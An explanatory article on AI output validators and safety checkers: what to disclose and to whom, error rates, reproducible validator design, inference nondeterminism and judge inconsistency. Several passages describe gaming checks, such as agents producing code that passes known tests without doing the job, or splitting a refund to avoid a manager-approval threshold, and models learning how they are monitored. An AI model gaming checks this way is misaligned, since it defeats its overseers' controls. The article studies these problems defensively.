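# Disclosure and Secrecy of Safety Checkers and Output Validators for AI Systems

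## What an output validator is and which parts of it can be disclosed

An output validator is a program that tests an AI system's output against stated constraints and returns a verdict of accept, block or flag. A constraint is a condition that a program can test, such as "the payment is under $500" or "the picture contains no nudity". The validator's specification is the full written set of constraints, kept separate from the code that does the testing. A validator that screens for harm is usually called a safety checker. Most people who use AI products have encountered one, for example when a picture didn't appear or a reply stopped halfway.

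Developers add validators because training a model to behave does not always work. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, describes filtering as an extra layer applied after training, when the model is used. The companies that run these filters publish some facts about them and withhold others. People disagree about whether they should, and often start by mistakenly treating "the filter" as a single thing that should be either open or secret.

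### One output, from the model to the user

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model, describes checks before and after a picture is generated. Text classifiers (models trained to sort content into categories) first scan the user's request and refuse it if it seems to break policy. If the request passes, a separate "safety reasoning model" checks all the text and images going into the generator. After the generator makes the picture, the safety reasoning model checks it, and the user sees it only if it passes.

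Strictly, only that last step validates an output, since the earlier ones inspect requests. But companies run and report on the layers together, so a published figure for "the safeguards" often covers both kinds of check.

A validator can check text while the model is still writing it. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier at Anthropic that scores a reply in batches as it comes out, together with the prompt. The classifier can therefore block a reply mid-sentence, and Anthropic's guide for programmers, *Refusals and fallback*, tells them to discard the partial reply.

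*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) points out that the developer who trains a model, the deployer who serves it and the user who queries it are generally different parties, and what they can do after a block differs a lot. Anthropic's API returns a block as an ordinary response marked as a refusal, usually with a category such as "cyber" or "bio". The business that built the application can let the refusal stand, retry the request on another Claude model of its choice, or let Anthropic choose the model.

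When the filter blocks text, Microsoft's cloud customers get an error or a "content_filter" mark instead. If Microsoft confirms a pattern of abuse, it emails the customer, normally allows a chance to explain or fix the problem, and may suspend access. Customers can change the filter's blocking threshold, but according to Microsoft's *Content filtering* they need approval to switch the filter off.

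The end user can do the least, and may not even know that a reply was blocked. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026), the researchers ran every reply through OpenAI's moderation classifier before it reached a participant's browser. If a reply was flagged, they suppressed it and generated new ones until one passed. Participants could report only the replies they saw, using a button on each one, and the researchers received no reports.

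### The main kinds

The simplest validators are format and rule checks. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a spending limit on an AI agent, a system that takes actions such as making bookings. When the agent proposes a payment, the validator only compares the amount with the limit.

Other validators compare an output with a list of known items. PhotoDNA, which Microsoft controls, computes a hash (a short fingerprint) of an image so that a program can look it up in a database of known child abuse images. François and colleagues note that this catches only images that somebody has already hashed, so it misses newly made or synthetic ones.

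A proof checker such as Lean accepts a mathematical proof only if every step follows from the axioms by fixed rules. It can't check whether the theorem is the one people wanted proved. A test suite runs code that an AI system has written and compares the results with expected ones. For example, a sorting function given 3, 1, 2 must return 1, 2, 3.

Safety classifiers detect content that no one can define with an exact rule. Microsoft, for example, uses neural networks that check content for four categories of harm (hate, sexual, violence and self-harm) and rate each at one of four severity levels, from safe to high.

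These kinds of validator differ in how repeatable their verdicts are. A validator is deterministic if the same input, rules and reference data always give the same verdict. Format checks, rule checks and list lookups are deterministic. Proof checkers are too, as long as the version stays the same and no time limit cuts the check short. Test suites are deterministic only if neither the code nor the tests depend on things like the clock, the network or random numbers.

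Classifiers need the most care, because their verdicts are repeatable only if engineers hold the rounding, the randomness and the tuning fixed. A network with fixed weights is mathematically a fixed function, but rounding can differ between machines and push a borderline score across the threshold. A model that writes out its reasoning before it answers usually has some randomness as well. When OpenAI graded test pictures for its system card, it took the consensus of ten judgements on each, which suggests that single judgements can differ. Operators also retune classifiers without notice. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, an outside test of an Anthropic filter, opens with the caveat that the filter runs on Anthropic's servers and can change while the model stays the same.

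### False accepts and false rejects

A validator can fail by passing an output that it should have blocked (a false accept) or by blocking one that it should have passed (a false reject). OpenAI's test of ChatGPT Images 2.0 in its standard mode gives real counts for half of the picture:

| Picture, as OpenAI's grader judged it | Safeguards caught it | Safeguards missed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
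| Violates policy | 658 | 27 (false accepts) | 685 |
| Does not violate policy | no figure (false rejects) | no figure | 2,427 |

The 27 misses are 3.9% of the 685 violating pictures but only 0.9% of all 3,112, and OpenAI reports the result both ways, as 96.1% caught and 99.1% safe. The share of violating pictures missed is the better measure of the validator, because the share of safe outputs also depends on how often the model makes violating pictures. In the "thinking" mode, where the model reasons before drawing, the safeguards missed 12.5% of violating pictures, about three times the share, yet 99.2% of outputs were safe because the model made far fewer violating pictures. The check on the finished picture alone missed 87 of the 685, and the check on the prompt caught 60 of those. OpenAI wrote the prompts to provoke violations, so these rates don't describe ordinary traffic.

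The empty cells matter too. A filter that blocked everything would have a perfect top row.

Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic report that their final system flagged 0.05% of production traffic, compared with 0.38% for its predecessor. Some of those flags were presumably correct, so the flag rate is an upper limit on the rate of false rejects. For their earlier prototypes, they set the thresholds to give a refusal rate of 0.1% on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and then measured how well the filter withstood attacks. Changing a threshold to reduce one type of error increases the other, so readers learn rather little when a company publishes only one of the two error rates.

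An average also doesn't show who bears the errors. In *False Positives in Azure OpenAI Content Filtering*, a programmer complains that Microsoft's filter blocked a French sentence about whether to address a user formally or informally, and labelled it "Sexual (medium)". That looks like a mistake, but other false rejects are deliberate. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company sets its classifiers to block some requests it knows are probably harmless, as a "safety margin", and that it made this margin larger than ever before for its Claude Fable 5 model. The company launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked. Two months later, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), an update cut the number of biology requests diverted to a weaker model by about 85% in testing.

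### What there is to disclose

The most basic facts to disclose about a validator are that it exists and where it sits. Even these can be disclosed only partly, as happened with Fable 5. Anthropic launched the model in June 2026 with a safeguard that detected requests about developing frontier language models and made the answers less effective without notifying the user. The programmer Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, describes the policy as "tucked away" in the system card. A patient reader of the card could learn that the safeguard existed, but users could not tell when it had degraded their answers. After an outcry, Anthropic apologised and promised to make the safeguard visible, as Goldman (2026) reported for Fortune in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Anthropic's guide for programmers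 now lists "frontier_llm" among the reasons for a refusal.

The next part is the specification, which for a classifier may be written in prose. Anthropic, for example, trains its biology filter on what it calls a constitution, a collection of rules that separate allowed from safeguarded content. Its August announcement describes how it rewrote the rules but doesn't include them.

The code is the program that applies the specification, and the parameters are the values it uses, such as a classifier's weights, the threshold above which it blocks, or the entries on a list. People who call a filter "open source" tend not to distinguish the two. PDQ, another tool for matching known abuse images, has public code, but François and colleagues note that such tools are useful only with databases that require permission to access. Similarly, the safety checker that came with the image generator Stable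 Diffusion had public code, but nobody could read its list of blocked concepts directly. Developers of some classifiers, such as Meta's Llama Guard, release the weights as well.

Test data are the examples used to measure a validator, and error rates are how often it misjudged them. Owners often describe the test data and release only some of the error rates. OpenAI assembled 772 images to test its filter for biological risk. The system card gives that number but no error rate, and describes the filter's accuracy only as comparable to that of OpenAI's text filters.

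Decision logs, which record each verdict, are the most sensitive part for customers because they contain what people typed. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* announces a scheme that keeps monitoring data in cloud storage the customer controls. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* explains that Anthropic still runs the detection, but its employees take no part in the human review.

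### Disclosed to whom

That scheme gives a bank its own logs but gives the public nothing, so it is neither fully open nor fully secret. At least five audiences can have different access: the public, business customers, auditors, regulators and the AI system being checked. Transparency rankings already distinguish between some of them. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores AI developers on what they disclose, has one question about which model behaviours are permitted or prohibited and another about extra safeguards for enterprise users. Government testers get more access than the public or enterprise users. Anthropic has promised designated US government partners early access to its safeguards to test them before a broad release.

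Less obviously, the AI system also belongs on the list, because a model can learn about its own checks from its training data, its instructions or the pattern of what gets blocked. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* publicly states that the company monitors everything the model does in internal use, including its written reasoning, and later models may well train on that statement. This matters more as models improve. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) describes Astra as harder to monitor through its written reasoning under some adversarial conditions.

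The table shows an invented example of the choices that the owner of a safety classifier could make. It isn't a recommendation, and an owner could choose differently for any cell.

| Part | Public | Business customers | Auditors | Regulators | The AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existence and placement | Open | Open | Open | Open | Open |
| Specification | Summary | Full text | Full text | Full text | Full text, used in training |
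| Code | Secret | Secret | Inspection on site | On demand | Secret |
| Parameters | Secret | Only the thresholds they set | Inspection on site | On demand | Secret |
| Test data | A few samples | A few samples | Full set | Full set | The public samples |
| Error rates | Overall | By category | By category, with counts | By category, with counts | Overall |
| Decision logs | Yearly totals | Their own | A random sample | After an incident | Yearly totals |

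The columns aren't fully independent. A later model can probably read whatever the public can, so the last column can't stay more restricted than the first for long. Anyone who can open a customer account, including an attacker, counts as a business customer.

### What the dispute turns on

How to fill in such a table depends partly on whether knowledge of a check helps people cheat. Cheating needn't be malicious. It also happens when a model produces code that passes known tests but doesn't do what the tests were meant to check. Anthropic gave a version of this worry as its reason for hiding the Fable 5 safeguard. In a statement quoted in LeoDex's *Anthropic Reverses Secret Claude Safeguard After AI Community Backlash*, the company argued that invisible safeguards "can be targeted more narrowly", with very few false positives. If that's right, visible safeguards wrongly reject more requests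 from harmless users.

Even if knowing how a validator works helps people cheat it, keeping it secret may not protect it. The secret has to be kept from people who can probe the system all day, and a design that is safe only while nobody understands it (security by obscurity) may fail all at once. Secrecy also keeps out people who would have reported flaws. How much protection secrecy provides, and for how long, is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between a threshold and a whole design.

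Outsiders may also be unable to check the owner's claims, a problem that independent testers of Fable 5 encountered. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an analysis from DeepLearning.AI, reports that in a test called Agents' Last Exam, the model passed 22.8% of the tasks it answered itself and 17.6% of those its safeguards diverted to an older model, for a combined 22.0%. The diverted tasks may have been harder. To separate the model's performance from the filter's effect, a tester would need to run the same tasks with the filter off, which only Anthropic can allow.

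## How a deterministic, reproducible validator is built

An outsider who doubts a validator's verdict can settle the matter by rerunning the check, but only if the developer designed it to be rerun. Even a deterministic program can be impossible to rerun a month later because the database has changed or nobody knows which version of the rules was in force.

Guntupalli (2026), in *Deterministic Execution Frameworks for Hybrid Symbolic–Probabilistic Computational Pipelines*, lists what has to stay fixed as S = (D, R, θ, σ), where D is the input document, R the ordered set of rules, θ the configuration and σ the system version. Guntupalli's engine looks for risky clauses in contracts, and its rules read only the contract. Many business validators also look things up in a database, so they need a fifth element, a copy of the data that the rules read.

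### A refund, step by step

Suppose a shop uses an AI agent to handle refunds. A customer paid $120 for an order, the shop has already refunded $30, and the agent now proposes to refund another $95.

The validator first parses the proposal into fixed fields: an order number, an amount and a destination card. It shouldn't extract the amount from a sentence like "I'll send back $95 of the $120", because a program can easily pick the wrong number. A strict parser rejects a proposal with a missing, unknown or duplicate field. Duplicates matter because programs that read JSON, the usual format for such data, handle repeated fields differently. If the validator keeps the first amount and the payment system keeps the last, the shop can pay an amount that the validator never checked. The simplest protection is to send the payment system the validator's parsed record, never the agent's original text.

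Next the validator normalises the values. "$95", "95.00" and "USD 95" all become the integer 9,500, in cents. It uses whole cents because computers store most decimal fractions inexactly, so 0.1 + 0.2 comes out slightly above 0.3. If a value has two plausible readings, the validator should reject it. For example, "1.234" means 1,234 in Germany but just over one in Britain. Normalising can also go too far. Khatchadourian (2026), in *Replayable Financial Agents*, warns against discarding fields just to make two runs agree, noting that the order of the fields may not matter to a tool but a changed account number usually does.

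The validator then takes a snapshot. It reads the order record once and copies the amount paid (12,000 cents), the amount refunded (3,000 cents), the original card, and the record's version number (say, 7), and it also records the current time. From then on, the rules use only this copy.

The shop's three constraints are now short predicates, statements that are either true or false:

| Constraint | Predicate | With the values filled in | Result |
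|---|---|---|---|
| Refund no more than the balance | amount ≤ paid − refunded | 9,500 ≤ 12,000 − 3,000 = 9,000 | Fails |
| Approval above $200 | amount ≤ 20,000, or a manager has approved | 9,500 ≤ 20,000 | Passes |
| Original card only | destination = original card | Same card | Passes |

The proposal is $5 over the $90 limit, so the validator blocks it. Writing the rules this way also exposes a gap that is hard to see in the English version. A refund of minus $95, which is a charge, would satisfy all three predicates, so the parser needs its own rule that the amount must be a whole number greater than zero.

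The validator needs a fixed rule of precedence to combine the results. A common rule is that a block overrides a flag, and a proposal is accepted only if no check blocks or flags it. It's worth evaluating every constraint even after one has failed. *Semantic Integrity Constraints* (Lee, Chan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a database save money by reordering checks according to their cost and how often they pass, which it estimates from samples. But if the program also stops at the first failure, a proposal that breaks two rules could be rejected for a different reason each time it is checked.

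A validator fails closed if it blocks the output whenever it can't finish a check, for example because the database doesn't answer. For each constraint, Lee and colleagues let the user choose whether the system, after a set number of retries, passes the faulty output along, drops the faulty record, or cancels the whole query. Passing faulty output along is plainly the wrong choice for a payment, but a validator that fails closed will produce a run of false rejects during a database outage.

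Errors should also have their own reason codes. In Khatchadourian's experiments, financial agents had to choose one of three labels for each case. When the program couldn't find a label in an agent's answer, it filled in the last one on the list, which was "investigate" for suspicious transactions and "quarantine" for faulty data. These defaults were sensibly cautious, but the logs didn't separate them from labels the agents had chosen, so nobody could later work out how many decisions were the agents' own.

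For the refund, a usable log entry would look roughly like this:

```
rules         refund-rules 4.2
program       build 1182, with library versions
input         order A-1017, amount 9500, card c1
input hash    (fingerprint of the line above)
snapshot      paid 12000, refunded 3000, card c1, record version 7
time used     2026-10-07 14:03:00 UTC
results       balance FAIL, approval PASS, card PASS
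verdict       BLOCK
reason        REFUND_EXCEEDS_BALANCE
```

The log entry should record what actually happened. Khatchadourian's logs, for example, listed a temperature of zero (the setting that removes deliberate randomness) for Anthropic's models, although the request had never included a temperature. Each retry also needs its own entry, or a later success hides the failed attempt before it.

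### Replaying the verdict

Suppose the bank sends back the earlier $30 two hours later because the transfer failed, and the shop corrects its record to show nothing refunded. The next week an auditor reruns the check against the live database. The predicate is now 9,500 ≤ 12,000, which is true, so the rerun accepts a refund that the log shows as blocked. The auditor can't tell whether the validator had a bug, somebody altered the log, or the data changed. With the snapshot, the rerun would use the old figures and block the refund again.

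Khatchadourian distinguishes two kinds of rerun. A live rerun tests what the system would do today, and a controlled replay with frozen data tests whether it did what it should have done then. Both are reasonable tests, but only the replay checks the original verdict. A hash of the old record isn't enough for a replay, because it shows that something changed but not what. The shop has to keep the values themselves, which puts customer data in the log and limits who can see it. Signed logs and cryptographic commitments can at least make later tampering evident.

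A snapshot creates a new risk. If two agents each propose a $50 refund on this order at the same moment, both checks read a balance of $90 and pass, and the shop pays out $100. Replaying the checks would not reveal the error, because each verdict would come out the same. To prevent this, the payment system should pay only if the order record is still at version 7, and otherwise send the proposal back for a new check.

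### Constraints that code can't test alone

The refund rules are easy because each one compares numbers or identifiers. Lee and colleagues worked with the Rhode Island Hospital to list the kinds of constraint that people want to put on language models' output when they process records, and many of those are harder:

| Class | Example from medical records | How a program can test it |
|---|---|---|
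| Domain | A dose lies within a possible range | Plain code |
| Inclusion or exclusion | A summary leaves out test results | Plain code for listed words, a model for meaning |
| Grounding | A lab result comes from the patient's record | Plain code for exact extracts, a model for summaries |
| Soundness | The reasoning behind a sepsis prediction is valid | A model |
| Relevance | A medical history contains no social history | A model |

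A sixth class, assertions, covers any other condition that the user can write down. Lee and colleagues say the domain class accounts for most uses, citing an earlier taxonomy rather than a count of their own. So a good deal of validation can be fully deterministic. Their grounding example also shows how a designer can make more of it deterministic. If the system must copy a lab result word for word, a text search can confirm that it appears in the record, whereas only another model can judge a paraphrase. The paper is a design proposal and doesn't report how well the checks perform.

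### Clocks, lookups and versions

Repeatability usually fails because the validator reads an input that nobody recorded, most obviously the current time. A rule that allows refunds for 30 days gives a different answer on day 31, and near midnight the answer depends on the time zone. Lee and colleagues' sample query computes each patient's age from the current date and uses that age to predict sepsis, so the same record can give a different result next year. Time limits are a subtler cause. A check that must finish within two seconds may pass on a fast machine and fail closed on a slow one. Limiting computation steps instead of seconds avoids this.

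Live lookups behave like the order record, except that the validator's owner often doesn't control the source. Lee and colleagues' examples include a rule that every web address in a report must lead to a working site. Whether a report passes can change over time, so the log has to keep the response.

Rewriting a validator in another language, or even just updating its libraries, can change its verdict on a borderline case although its rules stay the same. For example, if a restocking fee comes to exactly 12.5 cents, Python's standard rounding function gives 12 and JavaScript's gives 13. The solution is to record the library versions, which are easy to overlook, and keep a working copy of the old environment.

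But no one outside the company can keep a copy of a commercial model. Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025), in *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering*, tried to repeat 18 published studies that used OpenAI's models. They found only five fit to rerun and couldn't fully reproduce any of them. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, had to drop a planned comparison of two versions of Google's Gemini Pro because the cloud service retired the older one during the study.

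### Why a score near the threshold can flip

The rounding that can flip a borderline classifier verdict comes mostly from addition. A classifier adds up a great many numbers, and the computer rounds after each step, so the order of the additions can change the total. Suppose a toy classifier adds three pieces of evidence, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and blocks any score above 0.6. In ordinary double-precision arithmetic:

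(0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 = 0.6000000000000001, which is above 0.6, so it blocks.

0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) = 0.6, which is not above 0.6, so it accepts.

Language models usually compute with far fewer digits, which makes the gaps bigger. Zhang (2025), in *Notes & Learnings*, adds 1230, 23.4 and 23.4 in half precision, a 16-bit format. Adding from left to right gives 1276, but adding the two small numbers first gives 1277. Half precision has no digits left for fractions in numbers of that size, so adding from left to right drops about 0.4 twice.

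Most scores are far enough from the threshold that rounding doesn't change the result. A text generator is more sensitive to rounding because it produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and repeatedly makes close choices. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) explains that when the leading candidates are close, a small difference can change which token ranks first. Every later token is then based on different preceding text.

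In September 2025, Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab argued that the order of addition varies on the same machine mainly because the load on the server varies. To save time, a server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch depends on how many people are sending requests. The software splits up its sums differently for different batch sizes, so the same request can get different rounding depending on other users' traffic. The popular explanation was that a graphics chip runs many calculations in parallel and adds up the results in whatever order they finish. He and colleagues argued that this is mostly wrong because, as Willison (2025) quotes them, a typical pass through a model contains hardly any operations of that sort.

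Zhang repeats one of the team's demonstrations. Multiplying a single row of numbers by a large table should give the same result as multiplying 2,048 rows by that table and taking the first row of the output, but the results differed by as much as 1,669.25. Each result sums 4,096 products of up to a million, so the difference is small relative to the numbers being added.

*LLM Output Drift* (Khatchadourian and Franco, 2025) reports that Thinking Machines sent one prompt to a 235-billion-parameter model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different completions.

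The company also published a fix, a set of low-level routines that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes building them into SGLang, an open program for serving models. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) cites a reported slowdown of about 20% in matrix multiplication and notes that the results still depend on the type of chip. An independent verifier whose chips differ from the developer's therefore can't expect identical scores from this fix. The paper proposes a stricter method, which restricts the arithmetic to operations that every chip rounds in the same way.

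An easier measure that helps in most cases is to log the score as well as the verdict. If the original score was 0.6001 and the rerun gives 0.5999, the verifier can see that rounding explains why the verdict flipped. A change from 0.9 to 0.4 needs another explanation.

### Output drift in financial work

Khatchadourian and Franco, both at IBM, measured how much all this matters for tasks that a bank might automate. They gave five models three tasks: answering questions about banks' annual filings, writing client summaries in a fixed format, and turning questions into database queries. They ran each combination 16 times at temperature zero and 16 times at 0.2, for 480 runs in total, and counted how often the output was identical to the letter. At temperature zero they found:

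| Model | Questions on filings | Database queries | Client summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Granite 3 8B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 75% | 100% | 100% |
| Mistral Medium | 56.3% | 100% | 87.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% |

The paper concludes that large models are unsuitable for regulated work because inconsistency at that scale is a property of the architecture, so a bank should use a small model. The data don't support that conclusion, because five models are too few to separate the effect of size from that of other differences, including the software that serves them. The Thinking Machines result also suggests that the architecture isn't the cause, since its fix changes only how the server adds numbers, not the model.

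The perfect scores are also uncertain, because with 16 runs the 95% confidence interval for a score of 100% goes down to 80.6%. In Khatchadourian's later paper, the same Qwen model handled 50 cases of faulty financial data eight times each, again at temperature zero, and gave the same decision all eight times in only 94% of the cases. Calling the model deterministic was therefore evidently too strong, although the two results don't conflict, since the later task was different and the agent could use tools.

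The number of reruns affects such figures. Khatchadourian calculates that if a system gives one answer 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, the chance that *k* runs all agree is 0.9^*k* + 0.1^*k*. That is 73% for three runs and 43% for eight. A developer who reruns each case three times will report a steadier system than one who reruns it eight times, even if the systems are identical.

Requiring identical text is too strict for validators in one way, since two differently worded explanations can carry the same verdict, but comparing only final verdicts can be too lax. One of Khatchadourian's configurations, which used Claude Sonnet 4, repeated its decision on 84% of the data cases but its sequence of tools on only 26%. For a record with a negative trade price, all three runs ended in "quarantine", but only the first also called the tool that alerts a human. If the check was meant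 to get a person to look, the first run wasn't equivalent to the other two.

### Model-based judges

A judge is a language model that grades an output, and it's often the only option for constraints about meaning. Ayyagari, at Google, tested how consistent judges are with the model version fixed and the temperature set to zero. Four judges on Google's cloud each compared pairs of answers ten times. Verdicts flipped between runs at rates ranging from 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 9.7% for a Claude Sonnet model. The rate for the main judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was about 5% overall and about 40% on the items where its verdict ever changed. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found something similar with OpenAI's models. Lowering the temperature from one to zero cut the flip rate from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini.

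Ayyagari's main judge still ranked the competing models almost the same way on every rerun, because the flipped verdicts average out over hundreds of items. But a validator judges one output for one person, so averaging does not protect that person from a flipped verdict.

Grouping items in a judge's prompt can affect its verdicts more than rounding does. To save money, some developers put several items into one prompt, which is separate from batching on the server, and ask for all the verdicts at once. *Judged in Company* (2026) tested this on harm ratings and short-answer grading. Shuffling the items into new groups changed 14.8% of decisions for five small models and 10.1% for four larger ones. Taking a majority vote across batches helped only slowly, and even fifteen batches didn't restore the verdicts given when each item was judged alone. The obvious remedy is to judge one item at a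 time.

Harm judges in published safety tests can also be inconsistent. In *The Instability of Safety* (2025), the judge gave different verdicts on 0.44% of pairs of identical replies from one model and 3.61% of those from another. It ran at its default temperature, which probably explains some of the inconsistency.

If a constraint needs a judge, the developer can treat the judge's answer like the order record by asking once, storing the answer in the snapshot, and having the rest of the program work from it. Anyone can then replay the final verdict to confirm that the program handled the judge's answer correctly. The replay doesn't confirm that the judge would give the same answer again, so the owner should measure that separately and publish it as a flip rate. Guntupalli keeps the language model out of the decision altogether and uses it only to write an explanation after the rules have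 decided.

### Preventing bad output instead of rejecting it

The checks above all run after the model has produced an output. Constrained decoding works during generation instead. At each step, the program works out which tokens could still lead to a valid output and forbids the rest. Lee and colleagues describe how software libraries do this for JSON. The libraries turn the required format into a grammar, and the grammar into a small machine that tracks which symbols may come next. The output then has the right form by construction, so nothing has to be rejected or retried.

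Enforcing rules with a grammar as the model writes is almost strictly better than checking the output afterwards when the rules concern format, but it works less well for rules about content. Suppose the shop builds the $90 limit into the grammar, so that the agent can write only whole numbers of cents from 1 to 9,000. If the agent would otherwise write 9500, one digit at a time, the grammar forbids the last 0 because it would exceed the limit. The number ends at 950, and the customer gets $9.50. The output is valid and the log contains no rejection, so nobody learns that the agent got the balance wrong. Lee and colleagues recommend limiting the technique to simple constraints and telling the model about them in its prompt, for the related reason that it can otherwise force the model to produce text to which it assigns very low probability.

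A fixed output format doesn't make the content repeatable. Guntupalli ran a model three times on each of six documents, asking for contract findings in a strictly enforced format, and got three different results for every document. The temperature was 0.7, so some variation was to be expected, but the format didn't remove it.

Constrained decoding requires control over how the model generates text. A check on the finished output works with any model, and an outsider can repeat it without the model. A developer who uses constrained decoding should generally keep the output check too.

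### Bounding how often a model would fail

Neither method measures how often the model would break a rule if nothing stopped it. Developers usually estimate this by sampling many replies and counting the violations, which easily misses rare failures. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025), a tool from the University of Illinois, instead calculates bounds on the probability of a violation. It uses the probability that a language model assigns to every possible next token. The probability of a whole reply, μ(s), is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

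The tool builds a tree of possible replies. At each step it takes the most probable branch that it hasn't settled. If the branch is an unfinished reply, one run of the model gives the probabilities of all its continuations. If the reply is complete, a deterministic checker decides whether it passes. At any moment the probability P that the model satisfies the constraint lies between two bounds:

$$\sum_{\text{passed}} \mu(s) \;\le\; P \;\le\; 1 - \sum_{\text{failed}} \mu(s)$$

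Suppose the replies found to pass have a total probability of 0.70, those found to fail have 0.15, and the remaining 0.15 is unexplored. Then P is at least 0.70 if everything unexplored fails and at most 0.85 if everything unexplored passes. A developer who requires P to be at least 0.9 can already conclude that the model is too risky for this prompt. The bounds are sound, meaning they hold whenever the search stops, and more searching only narrows them.

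Wadhwa and colleagues tested five open models on 300 prompts for each of three tasks, and compared BEAVER with a method that samples replies and computes similar bounds. They called a prompt risky if the chance of a passing reply was below 0.9. BEAVER proved 1.2 times as many prompts risky as sampling did for insecure code, and 7.6 times as many for toxic text. For Gemma 3 12B, for example, it proved 281 of the 300 toxicity prompts risky, while sampling proved 52. Sampling proves fewer because it has to generate a complete reply each time, and repeated replies add no information. The third task tested whether models reveal email addresses from a leaked collection. The replies were very short and the two methods gave similar results, though sampling needed 13 times as many runs of the model.

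These replies were at most 32 tokens long, about a sentence or two. The number of branches grows with length, so the method can't yet handle an essay or a long program. It also needs the model's token probabilities, so it can be used only on open models or by developers testing their own models. It covers only ordinary sampling at temperature one.

BEAVER needs a validator, so it doesn't replace one. The deterministic checker at the end of each branch is the kind of program this section describes, and BEAVER's bounds are only as good as that checker. For toxic text, the checker was Detoxify, a classifier that blocks at a score of 0.5, so whether it is deterministic again depends on someone controlling the rounding.

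### A rule-based check in practice

Microsoft's *Separating Deterministic Extraction from AI Inference in Industrial Summarization* (2026) describes a system that summarises factory shift logs for the next crew and for compliance staff. In the first version, a single prompt turned the log into a JSON summary. Every summary was valid JSON, but all of them failed when the engineers ran a program to check that each required section was present and filled in. The model had silently dropped sections or left them empty.

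The engineers then checked each field to see whether the correct value already existed in the input. It did for over half of the fields, such as timestamps and severity levels, and plain code now copies those values. The model makes only the remaining judgements, like deciding which section an entry belongs in, and each answer includes the identifier of the entry it refers to. If the model returns a different value for a copied field, the system ignores it and logs the discrepancy. The share of summaries that met the rules rose from 0% to 47%, then 73%, then 100%.

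These are Microsoft's own figures, from 15 synthetic logs, so the middle steps amount to about 7 and 11 summaries. The team also used the failures on those logs to decide what to fix, so the final 100% is weak evidence of how the system will do on real ones. Part of the improvement came from a new entry the system writes when a shift had nothing to report, stating what it examined and that it found nothing. This lets the next crew tell a quiet shift from a software fault. But it also means that every required section exists by design, and the check can't show whether the model put the right events in it.

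### Repeatably wrong

A deterministic constraint gives correct results only if it expresses exactly what its author wanted. Lee and colleagues' claim that deterministic constraints are completely reliable and need no estimate of their error rate depends on this condition. Guntupalli's contract engine gave identical results across 20 runs on each of 15 documents, but on 85 synthetic contracts with known answers, it raised 14 false alarms and missed 5 clauses. Rerunning the engine reproduces these errors. One false alarm came from a contract that capped liability in general but contained the word "unlimited" in an exception. Two of the missed clauses were about lawyers' fees in employment contracts, with wording that the rules didn't cover.

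*DFAH-Bench* (2026) notes that an agent's decisions may be consistent because it overlooks the same fact each time.

A repeatable mistake is easier to fix than an erratic one because the developer can correct the rule, replay the old log and see which verdicts change. But someone has to notice the mistake first, and getting the same verdicts on every rerun won't reveal it. For example, the shop's second rule requires a manager's approval for any refund above $200, but it checks each refund separately. The agent can therefore refund a $600 order in four payments of $150 without asking anyone, and an auditor who replays the log will confirm that all four verdicts followed the rule.

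## When knowing the check makes it easier to pass without meeting its purpose

The shop's agent might split a $600 refund into four payments by accident. If it knows the limit is $200, it can also do so on purpose, which is the main worry about publishing a validator's rules.

A false accept is an output that passes a check without meeting its purpose. Gaming a check means changing an output to make it a false accept. If no false accepts are possible, even someone who knows everything about the validator can't game it, because every output it accepts meets the check's purpose. If false accepts are possible, publishing the validator's rules makes them easier to find.

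Publishing a validator's rules doesn't necessarily lead to more cheating, because it can also make honest work easier. Suppose an agent needs 5 units of effort to pass honestly, 4 to find an output that passes without meeting the check's purpose, and 2 more to produce that output. Cheating takes 6 units in total, so the agent does the work honestly. If publishing the rules reduces the effort of finding such an output from 4 units to 1, cheating takes only 3 and becomes the easier option. But if the published rules also clarify what the owner wants, so that passing honestly now takes 2, the agent does the work honestly again. These numbers are invented and would be hard to measure for a real validator, but both effects are real.

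### A threshold that everyone knows

Much of the theory comes from research on people who want a favourable decision, such as a loan or a school place. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) starts with the example of a school that selects its pupils. The school could use the number of books in a household, which predicts quite well how a child will do at school. But parents who learn this can fill the attic with unread books. Economists call the general problem Goodhart's law: a measure stops being a good measure when people make it their goal.

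Hardt and colleagues model this as a game with two players. The designer, called Jury, publishes a classifier that accepts or rejects. The agent, called Contestant, sees the classifier and can change its features from *x* to *x′* at a cost *c*(*x*, *x′*). It does so if

$$\text{gain from passing} > c(x, x')$$

Jury's aim is to give each agent the verdict that its original features deserved.

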